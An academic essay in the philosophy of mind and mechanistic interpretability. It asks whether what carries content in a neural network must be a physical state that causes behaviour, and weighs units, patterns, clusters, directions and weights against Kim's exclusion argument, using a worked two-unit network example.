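# Whether what carries content in a neural network must be a physical state that causes its behaviour

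## What the question asks

A neural network is a collection of simple units that pass signals to each other along connections of varying strength. Brains are networks of neurons, and since the 1980s researchers have built many artificial networks, loosely modelled on brains, that learn tasks from examples. People who study either kind tend to say that a state inside the network represents something, such as a vowel, the position of the pieces on a board, or the truth of a sentence. Philosophers call such a state a *vehicle*. Its *content* is what it is about, or the condition under which it is correct.

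The question is whether a vehicle, the thing in a network that carries content, must be a physical state that causes the network's behaviour. The usual view is that it must. This seems obvious for a single neuron or a switch, but much less so for the states many researchers now favour, which belong to a whole layer of units and can be described only by adding up or grouping the activity of many of them.

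### Vehicle and content

On a walker's map, a thin blue line stands for a river. The vehicle is the line itself, a strip of dry ink that a printer could describe completely without knowing what it stands for. The content is that a river runs past these villages and under that bridge. If the river shifts its bed, the map becomes wrong even though the ink hasn't changed. A written list of grid references could carry much the same content with a very different vehicle.

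Vehicles sometimes resemble what they are about. The philosopher Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, points out that the spatial relations among a map's symbols roughly match those among the places, and that this match seems crucial to how maps represent. The blueness of the ink does not matter in this way. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against assuming that vehicles share the properties of their contents, or the reverse. A thought about a triangle need not be triangular. Hurley herself was arguing against the assumption that a thought with the structure of a sentence must be carried by a sentence-like state.

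One example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. It learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. The two researchers grouped its internal states by similarity, pairing each with its nearest neighbour and then pairing the pairs. The states divided broadly into vowels and consonants, as Shea (2003) recounts in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. "Vowel" is the candidate content. The vehicle is whatever the states in the vowel group have in common, and it should be possible to describe that in numbers without mentioning vowels.

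*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting a pattern of activity from one language model, Alibaba's Qwen2, into another, Microsoft's Phi-3. The insertion reproducibly shifted Phi-3's output toward material associated with the original input, relative to a control, but the text Phi-3 then generated freely diverged in content from the source. The paper interprets this as the transfer of a vehicle, though not necessarily of its content. That interpretation assumes that the pattern is the same vehicle in both models, which is open to doubt. Researchers usually tell vehicles apart by their effects on later processing, according to Martínez (2025) in *Mental Representation*. A pattern that has different effects in a different network may therefore be a different vehicle.

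Current research terms make the distinction easy to lose. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks do what they do, the standard word is "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use it both for a piece of the network, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The complaint is fair. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states the field's best-known hypothesis as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space", where the features are contents and the directions are vehicles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes directions as encoding features, but elsewhere identifies features with the directions themselves.

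### Units, patterns and state space

Each unit in an artificial network has a number, its *activity*. The unit computes this number by multiplying the activity of every unit that feeds it by the *weight* of the connection between them, adding the results and applying a fixed rule to the total. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network gets most of its examples right. Input units receive the stimulus, output units give the answer, and the layers in between are *hidden layers*. The activities of all the units in one layer at one moment make up an *activation pattern*.

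Most of the difficulties arise even in a network small enough to check by hand, such as one with two hidden units and one output unit. Both connections to the output unit have weight 1, and it fires when the hidden units' activities add up to more than 1. Suppose someone has trained this network to fire for vowels.

| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the *a* in "cat" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | fires |
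| the *o* in "hot" | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | fires |
| the *t* in both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | does not fire |

Each pattern of activity can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each unit. The space of all such points is the layer's *state space*. It is a plane for two units and has thousands of dimensions for a layer of a large language model. In the plane, the patterns that fire the output all lie on one side of the line where the activities sum to 1. The two vowel points are about 0.57 apart, and the consonant is 0.99 from one and 1.14 from the other. When training leaves the patterns for similar inputs close together like this, researchers call the group a *cluster*.

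A point also has a position along any chosen *direction*. Its position along (1, 1), which runs diagonally up the plane, is the sum of the two activities (divided by √2 to give a true length). Both vowel patterns sum to 1.7, so they have the same position along this direction. Moving from one pattern to the other lowers unit 1 by 0.4 and raises unit 2 by 0.4. That step is at right angles to (1, 1) and doesn't change the output. In an image network of the kind that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes, pictures of cats score high along directions for furriness, pointed ears and many other features, so they end up near one another.

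A *token* is a single occurrence, such as the pattern (0.9, 0.8) in this machine at 3:02. A *type* is a kind to which many tokens can belong. Shea's 2003 thesis proposes clusters as the vehicles, with each token vehicle being one activation pattern and the cluster being its type. The dispute is over types, or which of the pattern's many properties makes it the vehicle it is. Hardly anyone disputes that a particular pattern occurred and the output fired.

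Philosophers use two terms for the way such properties depend on the units. Higher-level properties *supervene* on lower-level ones when the higher-level ones cannot differ unless the lower-level ones do. Whether a pattern lies beyond the line supervenes on the two activities, because a pattern cannot cross the line unless at least one activity changes. But the activities can change without the pattern crossing the line, as when unit 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.85. *Realisation* is a stronger relation, in which having the lower-level properties constitutes having the higher-level one. A layer with activities 0.9 and 0.8 thereby has a sum above 1, and many other pairs would realise the same property.

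What the lower level includes matters, because whether a pattern sums to more than 1 depends only on the two activities, but whether it fires the output also depends on the weights and the threshold. If the second weight is changed to −1, the output receives only 0.1 from the pattern (0.9, 0.8) and stays off.

### Why realists want physical causes

*Realists* about representation hold that vehicles are real features of the system. *Instrumentalists* hold that talk of inner representations is useful for predicting behaviour, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Shea traces the central realist idea to the invention of mechanical computers, which made it possible to think of representations as physical particulars, individual things with a place and a time. These particulars act on one another through their non-semantic properties, but in ways that respect what they mean. In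 an adding circuit, for example, voltages that stand for 2 and 3 go in, and voltages that stand for 5 come out. The circuit responds only to the voltages, not to the numbers they stand for, but the engineer has wired it so that the output stands for the sum of the inputs.

This gives the realist an account of how a system gets its answers. Two machines might give the same answer to every sum, even though one works in steps and the other looks the answer up in a table, and only a description of their internal workings distinguishes them. Shea also predicts that, if vehicles are real, a representation should last as long as the internal type that carries it, a system should gain and lose representations piecemeal, and an error at one step should spread only to later steps that rely on it. An instrumentalist has no particular reason to expect any of this.

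The causal argument, as Shea put it in the thesis, is that contentful states should be physically realised if they are to be causally relevant to behaviour. Someone who doubts that representations cause anything can accept this conditional without accepting that contentful states are physically realised. The argument also gives a realist less than they need. Suppose that every occurrence of "vowel" in a network had some physical state behind it, but a quite different sort of state each time. Each state could have its effects, but that wouldn't explain why "vowel" so regularly led to the same output. Shea recognises this and asks for some property of the mechanism that the occurrences share. Finding that property and showing that it helps explain the output is harder than finding a physical state for each occurrence.

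In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), the philosopher Frances Egan defines a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for producing behaviour. This excludes abstract objects, which have no causal powers. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she too uses the example of an adder, which she describes with two mappings. A *realisation function* links physical states to the vehicles they realise, for instance the various electrical states that all count as the numeral 2. An *interpretation function* links vehicles to contents, here the numeral to the number. (She regards the contents as a gloss on the theory, which is a separate and more contested claim.) On this account, patterns of activity over hidden units can be vehicles, provided that a model treats them as causes and assigns them contents.

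Egan qualifies the definition in a footnote to the 2014 paper, warning that the simple picture of the adder is not quite right "because representational vehicles are not physical state types". Describing something as a symbol, or as a node in a network, already leaves out much of its physics. A memory cell holds a 1 across a range of charges, and another machine might store its 1s as magnetised spots. Egan compares vehicles with genes, which molecular biologists group by the proteins they produce while ignoring some of their chemical differences, and she thinks realism about vehicles is as reasonable as realism about genes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir likewise describes a vehicle, on her view, as the result of grouping physical states into a more abstract causal structure.

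In an artificial network, this grouping starts with the activation pattern itself. One chip stores the 0.9 on unit 1 as electric charge, and a different chip would store it differently. So even an exact activation pattern is a higher-level property of the hardware, as regions and directions are. If distance from the physics disqualified a direction, it would disqualify the units too.

A vehicle in Egan's sense therefore has to be abstract enough to be physically realised in many ways and concrete enough to cause things. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies report that vehicles in her 2025 book are still concrete, physically realised structures with causal powers, though they doubt that scientists can identify such structures without relying on content.

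### Physical, causal, explanatory

The question of whether a vehicle of content must be a physical state that causes behaviour combines at least three questions, and someone could answer yes to one and no to another.

The requirement that the vehicle be physical might mean only that each token is some physical state or other, which few would deny. It might instead mean that the type is a physical type, which Egan rejects in a footnote. Some candidates are awkward even on the first reading. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a case in which the vehicle for "the two shapes are the same" cannot be just a set of points in state space, and suggests thinking of it as an operation. An operation takes place in a physical machine, but it is something the machine does, so "state" may not be the right word for it.

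A physical state can track a feature of the input without causing any behaviour. Suppose the small network had a third hidden unit that came on for every vowel, but its connection to the output had a weight of zero. The unit's activity would be physical and would perfectly indicate whether the sound was a vowel, but the output would be the same without it. Anyone who requires vehicles to cause behaviour has to deny that this activity is a vehicle, at least in this network. A weaker requirement is that a vehicle be *able* to affect behaviour, which would include a stored memory that goes unused all day. The effect on behaviour may also be indirect. Williams and colleagues describe vehicles as acting on other vehicles and only ultimately generating the output, so a vehicle could be several steps removed from behaviour.

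A separate question is whether what carries content must explain the network's behaviour, because not every cause does. The power supply is among the causes of the output's firing, but it doesn't explain why the network fires for vowels and not for consonants. Some facts also explain behaviour without being causes. The fact that the output responds only to the sum explains why "cat" and "hot" have the same effect, but it is not an event that could cause anything. The answer also depends on what one wants explained. Hurley separates what explains a particular thought on a particular occasion from what explains why the thinker has thoughts of that type at all, and she uses "vehicle" only for the first. In her sense, a vehicle explains why the output fired just now, while the network's training explains why it has any state for vowels.

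### Four candidates in a two-unit network

Suppose the network has just received the *a* in "cat". The hidden pattern is (0.9, 0.8) and the output fires. Which state carries the content "vowel"?

The most concrete candidate for what carries the content is the activity of one unit. But the units contribute differently for different vowels. When their activities are (0.9, 0.8), neither would reach the threshold alone. When they are (0.5, 1.2), unit 2 would reach it alone, and unit 1 could fall to zero without changing the result.

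The exact pattern across both units is a better candidate because it is certainly enough to fire the output. But it is far more specific than necessary. Changing 0.9 to 0.89 gives a different pattern with the same result, and if the exact pattern is the vehicle, the *a* and the *o* have different vehicles that happen to have the same content.

A region of state space would provide a single vehicle. The region could include everything beyond the line, or only the area close to the patterns that vowels actually produce. But a region is a collection of possible patterns, and the layer can be in only one of them at a time. This raises the question of whether being in the region causes anything that being at the particular point does not already cause.

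That leaves the position along the direction (1, 1), which is the same for both vowels and determines the output. It is also more specific than the region, since the pattern (0.6, 0.5) is beyond the line too, but at 1.1 rather than 1.7. That difference has no effect on an output that either fires or does not, but it would matter a great deal if the output's strength grew with the sum. However, no single part of the network holds the value 1.7 until the output unit adds the hidden layer's two values, 0.9 and 0.8.

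## What in a network could carry content: units, patterns, clusters, directions and weights

To choose among the four candidates in the two-unit network, we need some idea of what a vehicle is supposed to explain. In his thesis, Shea reaches one by answering a sceptic who thinks that trained networks work by "brute associationism". On this view, a network has so many adjustable weights that training can fit it to almost any set of examples, and there is nothing more to understand about how it gets the answers right. Shea replies that fitting the old examples doesn't explain why many trained networks also get new examples right, including ones whose input codes differ from everything in training.

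A network's wiring, its weights and the rule each unit applies determine its response to every possible input. But a description in these terms fits only that one network. Training the same architecture twice on the same examples usually produces two quite different sets of weights, because the result depends on the random initial weights and the order of the examples. Both networks may classify vowels correctly, but a list of their weights won't show what they have in common.

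Shea therefore looks for a way of sorting a network's internal states into types that meets four demands:

1. The types abstract from particular weights and particular patterns of activity.
2. They correspond to something in the network that could be the mechanism by which it does its task.
3. Different networks trained on the same task can have them in common.
4. They help to explain how a network gets new inputs right.

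He calls such a sorting a "syntax", without implying that the states combine as words do in a sentence. The demand about new inputs brings in content. A description of internal states can show that a new sound produced the same kind of state as the old ones, but why it did so depends on something the sounds themselves have in common.

### Single units

Researchers who train a network decide what its output units stand for. Many have also assigned content to each hidden unit by looking for what the inputs that excite it have in common. The result is often an awkward list, such as "an *a* after a hard consonant, or an *e* at the end of a word". This kind of content is usually called a *microfeature*. On this approach, a pattern across the whole layer stands for a blend of microfeatures, weighted by how active each unit is.

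This does badly on most of the four demands. Two networks trained on the same task rarely have units that respond to the same list of inputs. Adding one unit to a layer changes the content of every pattern in it. And a list of the past inputs that excited a unit gives no reason to expect the right response to a new input.

Shea's strongest objection to the microfeature approach concerns untrained networks. The weights of such a network are random, but each hidden unit already responds more strongly to some inputs than to others, so there is always some list of inputs for it to stand for. The approach therefore implies that an untrained network, which can't yet do anything, represents as much as a working one, and Shea takes this as a reductio.

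The objection counts against assigning content to a unit based only on its responses, but less clearly against the view that units carry content. Someone who favours units could require that a unit also contribute to correct performance, which would exclude units in the random network but keep some in trained networks. Shea himself notes that a cluster sometimes corresponds to a single unit.

Later, Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, put the point in terms of information. A unit carries information about a property if its activity changes the probability that the property is present. This is a very weak condition, since every unit in a network carries information about countless things, before training as well as after. His example is an input code for colour patches. An instrument measures how much light a patch reflects at 12 wavelengths. Each reading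 is converted to a whole number from 0 to 255 and written as eight binary digits, which makes 96 input units. A single unit might hold the third digit of the seventh reading. Its activity surely correlates with something about the patch, but it makes sense only as part of an eight-digit number. Shea makes a similar claim about a class of networks he described in 2007, in which what carries content is spread over hidden units that don't themselves carry any. He allows that designers sometimes build networks in which each unit does have a meaning, as in the semantic networks of the 1960s.

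In brains, even someone who settles on single neurons still has to say which state of the neuron is the vehicle. Most neurons fire at some base rate all the time, so a researcher who thinks a neuron represents something by firing faster, as single-neuron recordings encourage people to think, has to choose and justify a threshold for "on". Studies that Shea cites suggest that in one brain area, the timing of a cell's firing relative to a rhythm across the population matters as well. Burnston argues more broadly against treating separate parts of the brain as vehicles for separate contents, drawing on the machine-learning methods that neuroscientists now use to analyse their recordings.

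### Exact patterns

An exact activation pattern is part of the mechanism, since it is what the next layer receives. But it fails the other demands almost by definition. A pattern specified to enough decimal places may never occur twice, because a new input will generally produce a different one. A pattern over all the units of a five-unit network also can't recur in a network with ten.

Shea compares the mistake to treating every voltage in a computer as its own symbol, when the machine counts anything from 0 to 1.4 volts as a 0 and anything higher as a 1. The computer's designers chose that dividing line, but nobody chose one for a hidden layer, so deciding where to draw it is a real problem.

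### Clusters

Shea himself takes the vehicles to be clusters. To find them, a researcher freezes the weights after training, presents the samples again and records the hidden pattern that each produces. The researcher then plots the patterns for the samples that the network classifies correctly, and groups points that lie close to one another and far from the rest. Closeness is relative to the spread of points in that layer, so the method doesn't need a measure of distance that applies to every network.

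We should expect clusters to form in the hidden layer, because training requires all samples of one kind to end up in the same place at the output layer, even if their input codes are scattered. Bringing similar samples together in the hidden layer is a step towards that.

Patterns that are close together also have similar effects on the next layer. The totals they produce at a downstream unit can differ by at most the distance between the patterns multiplied by the length of that unit's weight vector. The output unit in the small network has weights (1, 1), so its weight vector has a length of about 1.41, and two patterns 0.1 apart produce totals that differ by at most about 0.14. A limit of this kind holds for any fixed weights, but it is loose when the weights are large. Shea concludes that only closeness ensures similar treatment whatever the weights are.

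But given a trained network's weights, closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for two patterns to have the same effect. The patterns for "cat" and "hot" are 0.57 apart and have exactly the same effect. The patterns (0.50, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.50) are only 0.014 apart, but they sum to 0.99 and 1.01, so the first leaves the output off and the second turns it on.

Shea sees the problem and suggests a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. The researcher works out how much a small step from each point would change the next layer's response, then redraws the clusters using the places where the response changes sharply. Clusters with no sharp change between them may merge, and a cluster that contains one may divide. In the two-unit network the response changes sharply only where the activities sum to 1, so the redrawn clusters are the two sides of that line. This seems like the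 right result, but each cluster is now a region defined by a direction and a threshold instead of by closeness.

Shea's view has two versions, which discard different amounts of detail. On the more radical version, all the patterns in a cluster count as the same vehicle, like all the voltages that count as a 1. On the modest version, the centres of the clusters are the basic vehicles, and any other pattern is a combination of them. The radical version loses information whenever a pattern's position within its cluster affects later processing. To address this, Shea allows several levels of vehicle, with finer types inside coarser ones.

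Clusters best explain how a network succeeds on new inputs. When a trained network handles new samples correctly, the hidden-layer patterns they produce often fall into clusters that the training samples had already formed. The network then processes the new samples as it did the old ones. If the new samples fall into those clusters because they share a task-relevant property with the old ones, that explains the network's success. On Shea's theory, a cluster's content is the relevant property that its samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters. If a new sample falls into the cluster but lacks that property, the network misrepresents it and usually produces a wrong output.

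Shea's main example is NETtalk's vowels and consonants, but it is a little weaker than he suggests. He describes each output unit as standing for one phoneme, which would mean that the hidden layer separated vowels from consonants although the outputs did not mark that distinction. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded the phonemes by features such as voicing and vowel height, so much of the distinction was already in the outputs they trained the network to produce. One of Jeffrey Elman's networks is a better example. It learned to predict the next word in a text, starting from arbitrary codes for the words, and its hidden patterns fell into nouns and verbs, with the nouns dividing further into animate and inanimate.

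Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered analyses of this kind in light of work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had recovered similar linguistic categories from statistics on which words occur near each other. If those statistics are enough to produce the categories, finding them in a hidden layer may show only that the layer preserves regularities in its training text. I think the clusters are still real features of the layer, since Elman's codes for single words contained no such groups. But Thornton's point casts doubt on whether the network uses "animate noun" for anything. Researchers can't settle that with a diagram of clusters; they have to change the layer's state and see what happens.

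Clusters also pass the test of the untrained network, but partly because Shea plots only samples that the network classifies correctly, and an untrained network does that only by luck. The same restriction would help someone who argues that single units carry content.

### Whether different networks share their clusters

In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published a way to compare networks with different weights and even different numbers of units. They trained networks to classify 627 colour samples from the Munsell Book of Color as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which needed 96, 12, 5 and 1 input units, and gave the networks between 1 and 10 hidden units.

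According to Shea, after training, Laakso and Cottrell presented all the samples again, recorded the hidden patterns and measured the distance between every two patterns. With 627 samples, there are 196,251 pairs. They ranked the pairs from closest to most distant and compared the rankings between networks, with a score of +1 for perfect agreement and −1 for perfect mismatch. This method can compare a hidden layer of three units with one of ten, even though they have no axes in common, because both layers give rankings of the same pairs.

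The scores were high for every comparison, except where a network had fewer than three hidden units. The input layers did not score highly against one another, so the agreement arose as the networks processed the input codes.

Shea uses this against Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that two layers with different numbers of units could not have states with the same content, because each extra unit would add a dimension of meaning. That follows if units are the vehicles of content. But if clusters are the vehicles, layers of different sizes can have states with the same content, because they can sort the samples into the same groups.

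Still, the result is weaker evidence for shared vehicles than it first appears. The test compares how points are arranged and doesn't measure clustering, so two networks could score highly with their points spread out evenly. All the networks were also trained to output the same five colours, and Shea concedes that their hidden layers seem only to approximate these output categories. The evidence would be stronger if the networks agreed on some intermediate grouping that the task didn't specify. Shea also cites work by Michael Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task could arrive at quite different arrangements.

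Two networks might form the same clusters but place them differently relative to one another, so a different arrangement doesn't establish different vehicles. Nor can we conclude that two networks share a mechanism because their arrangements are similar. Neuroscientists now often compare brains with artificial networks using representational similarity analysis, a related method that also works from the distances between patterns. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that incorrect inferences about mechanism from such comparisons could explain why the method has produced contradictory findings, particularly about vision in primates and deep networks.

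### Directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in a layer's state space, and the pattern's position along that direction corresponds to how strongly the feature is present. The whole pattern is then roughly a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions and a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths. A downstream unit already takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can recover one of these strengths if it has the right weights. The recovery is exact if the directions are at right angles and approximate if they nearly are.

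Directions have an advantage over clusters when features combine. Ten features that can each be present or absent allow 1,024 combinations, which might require 1,024 clusters but only ten directions. An input may also combine features in a way that never occurred in training. The resulting pattern then falls outside every existing cluster, so Shea's explanation of success on new inputs does not apply. This problem does not arise if the network responds to furriness and to pointed ears along separate directions.

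Shea considered a similar idea in 2003. Where some clusters are sums of others, he allowed that the basic vehicles may be a few components from which a researcher can generate the rest. But he worried that the components could be chosen in many ways. For example, the points in the two-unit plane can be described by the activities of unit 1 and unit 2, by their sum and difference, or by positions along any two directions that aren't parallel. To guard against this, Shea said that most components should correspond to a region where some cluster lies. The linear hypothesis has no such safeguard, and perhaps no picture produces a pattern that is high for furriness and for nothing else.

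If a direction counted as a vehicle whenever a researcher could read a feature off it, directions would be too easy to find. When a layer has at least as many units as there are samples, then barring coincidences, some direction separates the samples into any two groups. An untrained network of that size has a "vowel" direction, and it also has a direction for whichever half of the samples came up heads in a series of coin tosses. Shea's objection to single units would therefore apply to directions as well. In general, a direction is a serious candidate when later parts of the network respond to it. In the small network, (1, 1) is special because the output unit's weights are (1, 1).

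The hypothesis also has exceptions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, where Sunday is next to Monday and counting forward by a number of days is a rotation. A single direction cannot represent this circle. Along the direction from the centre to Monday, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same position (about 0.62 on a circle of radius 1), so a second direction is needed to tell them apart.

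In the same year Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a sequence. They found that some of these networks kept the items apart by storing each position at a different order of magnitude. A larger value along a direction therefore meant a different place in the sequence, whereas on the linear hypothesis it would mean more of the same feature. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of characters so far in a line of text corresponds to a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

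These exceptions count against the claim that every vehicle is a direction, but they don't support the view that vehicles are single units. A position on a circle or a curve, like a position along a line, is a property of the whole layer, and a researcher has to look at several activities together to find it.

### Weights, and relations between patterns

A network's activity changes with every input, whereas its weights normally stay fixed after training. If weights carry content, it would therefore have to be something general, such as how vowels differ from consonants, rather than that *this* sound is a vowel. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of the patterns that pass through it.

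Single weights meet Shea's demands even less well than single units do, because training the same network twice usually produces quite different weights. A property of several weights together may meet them better. In the two-unit network, the weights (1, 1) with a threshold of 1 divide the plane along the same line as the weights (2, 2) with a threshold of 2, so two networks could share that dividing line without sharing a single weight. The line is also part of the mechanism, although it has no effect until some activity arrives. A further problem is that the same weights help with every input, so separate pieces of stored information may never be able to act separately.

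The boundary between weights and activity is not entirely sharp in a language model. The model stores a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and these numbers are weights set by training. When the token appears in a text, the model copies its list into the first layer as an activation pattern. The same numbers are then both standing information and a temporary state.

Mallory argues that we shouldn't expect such a system to have only one kind of vehicle. In transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, he counts directions as vehicles, but he thinks the distances between activation patterns carry content too. Components called attention heads make this possible by comparing the patterns for different tokens. An attention head transforms each pattern in two learned ways, into a "query" and a "key". It then multiplies the query for one token by the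 key for another, number by number, and adds up the results. The total determines how much information passes from one token to the other. Leaving out the learned transformations, the patterns for "cat" and "hot" in the small network would give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.41, while "cat" and the consonant would give 0.26. The total isn't strictly a distance, because it also depends on how long the two patterns are.

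The two-unit network contains no operation of this kind. Nothing in it compares the patterns for the two vowels, and only an observer uses the distance between them. Mallory thinks the same is true of recurrent networks that compress everything into one hidden state. On his view, a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the system uses the relation between the vehicles. Other vehicles don't need such relations. For example, the numbers that identify tokens may be only labels, so that token 512 need not be more like token 513 than like token 9,000.

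He also distinguishes the number of ways a medium can vary from the number that matter to the operations using it. The small network's hidden layer can vary in two dimensions, but its output unit is sensitive to only one. This fits the cases of clusters and directions, which became plausible candidates only once the next layer's weights were considered. It also suggests that the right kind of vehicle may differ between architectures. For example, in networks with feedback, whose activity cycles until it settles, Shea takes the vehicles to be processes, such as the movement of activity towards a stable pattern, rather than the brief states along the way.

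### How outside samples pick out an inside state

State space contains indefinitely many regions, and looking only at the network gives a researcher no reason to prefer one set of them to another. Shea selects the regions by presenting the colour chips used in training and seeing where their patterns fall. So the chips, which are not part of the network, help to determine what its vehicles are. He admits that this may look anything from exciting to alarming, because vehicles are supposed to belong to a system's internal workings.

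Shea's defence is that the samples are needed only to determine which internal similarities matter. Once someone has found the cluster, they can describe it by its position in state space without mentioning colour chips or anything else outside the network. The particular patterns are inside the network whatever its surroundings, but outside factors partly determine which of them count as the same type. Shea thinks it less likely, though he can't rule it out, that outside factors also determine how the network divides into particular states. He rejects the more extreme view that a vehicle might itself be partly in the system and partly in the world.

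Shea insists that vehicles are internal for causal reasons. His causal argument requires states with the same content to share some property of the mechanism. A shared outside source can't be that property, because the output unit receives activity through its connections and can't respond to where that activity came from. So the property has to be internal and affect what happens next. Shea also thinks that later processing must be able to act on a vehicle as a whole, and he knows of no clear model of how it could do so if the vehicle were partly inside the network and partly outside it.

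If two networks have exactly the same weights, and one got them by training on colours and the other by a manufacturing accident, every region of state space has the same effects in both. Yet on Shea's theory, only the trained network has clusters that count as vehicles, because only it has a history of samples to select them. So, oddly, being a vehicle adds nothing to what a state does. Shea can accept this, because he needs vehicles only to be causes, not to cause things *by being vehicles*. But then lying in a certain region, the property that the samples select, has to make a causal contribution, and the exact pattern of activity already seems enough to produce the output.

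## The argument that network-level states cause nothing

When the small network receives the *a* in "cat", its output unit adds 0.9 and 0.8, gets 1.7 and fires. We can explain that sum without mentioning a region of state space. The pattern does lie beyond the line where the activities add up to 1, but this can seem to be a fact that accompanies the pattern and does nothing. Shea raised this worry about his own proposal, asking how a cluster can cause anything if a particular pattern of activation causes the activity in the next layer. Clusters might be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they accompany the causes of behaviour without being among them.

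The worry is a case of the *exclusion argument*, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed against the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Applied to the small network, it has four premises:

1. Whether the hidden layer is in the region beyond the line supervenes on its exact activation pattern.
2. The exact pattern is sufficient to fire the output unit, given the network's weights and threshold.
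3. An effect has no second sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined, as a death is when two marksmen hit the victim at once.
4. Being in the region is not the same property as having the exact pattern.

If the firing is not overdetermined, then being in the region doesn't cause it. The same reasoning applies to every other effect a region might have, so regions cause nothing.

Gozzano (2008) sets out Kim's own version of the argument in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*. It begins by supposing that one mental property causes another. Kim argues that something can cause such a property only by causing the physical state that realises it. In a network with several layers, a cluster in one layer could therefore cause a cluster in the next only by causing some exact pattern there, but the exact pattern in the earlier layer has already done that.

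The supervenience premise is hard to deny, because a pattern can't enter or leave a region unless an activity changes. Shea uses training samples to choose which regions matter, but the samples don't affect whether a given point lies inside a given region. The sufficiency premise is easier to defend for artificial networks than for the mind. Kim has to assume that physical events always have physical causes, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) points out, seems to be a substantive claim about the world. In an artificial network, anyone can check that the activities are sufficient by multiplying them by the weights. When a language model picks its next word partly at random, the pattern fixes only the probabilities, but this doesn't give the region a causal role. That leaves the premises about identity and exclusion open to dispute.

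### Whether the region is a second cause at all

One reply is that there is only one cause. The layer's being in the region at 3:02 and its having the pattern (0.9, 0.8) then may be a single event under two descriptions. This is probably right, but it does little to show that being in the region made a difference, because an event can have an effect because of some of its properties and not others. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, borrows an example from Fred Dretske in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The shriek is a single event, but it breaks the glass because of its pitch and loudness, and the meaning of the words is irrelevant. Likewise, even if there was only one event in the hidden layer, we can still ask which of its properties mattered.

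Some philosophers, including John Heil and David Robb, go further and say that the instances of the two properties are also identical. On their view, the layer has one particular feature at 3:02, which belongs to both types and causes the output. Critics reply that we can still ask whether the feature causes the output as a member of one type or of the other. This matters for vehicles because the vehicle type was meant to explain why "cat" and "hot" have the same effect even though their particular features are different.

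Kim prefers to break up the higher property. He thinks there is no such property as pain in general, only pain-in-humans, pain-in-octopuses and so on, each identical to some physical property. In a network, the pieces would have to be much smaller, because the two vowels have different patterns even within one machine. "Beyond the line" would break up into as many properties as there are points beyond the line, and the vowels would no longer share a vehicle.

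Sydney Shoemaker's *subset view* keeps the two properties distinct but denies that they compete. A property gives whatever has it certain causal powers, and Shoemaker holds that the powers of a realised property are a subset of the powers of the property that realises it. Suppose the small network had a second output unit with weights (1, −1), which fires when its total is above 0. It would fire for "cat", whose pattern gives it a total of 0.1, but not for "hot", whose pattern gives it −0.7. Being beyond the line gives the layer the power to fire the original output unit. The exact pattern for "cat" gives the layer that power and others, including the power to fire the new unit. On this view, the region and the pattern no more compete than a man and his foot do when he steps on someone's toe, a comparison taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia.

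The Brains Blog's *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties* defends Shoemaker's approach. In a comment on it, Eric Thomson objects that one higher-level property would still cause another only because of what happens at the lower level. This is a fair point against anyone who wants the region to have a power that the pattern lacks, but it is unclear why a vehicle would need such a power. If the region had one, the exact pattern would not have been sufficient for the output.

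A better objection is that the subset view lets too many regions qualify as causes. The pattern for "cat" lies in countless regions, and many of them have the power to trigger the output. The view explains how a region could be a cause, but not which region is the cause. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* also asks whether the subset view leaves each effect with one cause too many, and argues that we can't answer this without first examining more closely what causation is.

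### Whether one sufficient cause rules out another

Yablo introduces the exclusion principle in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel. A twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn and gives orders to the town. He points, and windows light up, clocks boom and the sun rises. We don't think he makes the clocks boom, because the cogwheels inside them already guarantee that they will.

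The principle gives the right answer about the boy. But the boy and the cogwheels are independent of each other, whereas the exact pattern guarantees that the layer is in the region. This matters because the usual test for overdetermination is whether each cause would have produced the effect without the other. Either marksman alone would have killed the victim. If the layer had been in the region with some other pattern, the output would still have fired. But the layer could not have had the pattern (0.9, 0.8) without being in the region, so the test can't be applied in the other direction. The region and the pattern therefore don't overdetermine the output as the two marksmen overdetermine the death, and there is no coincidence to explain.

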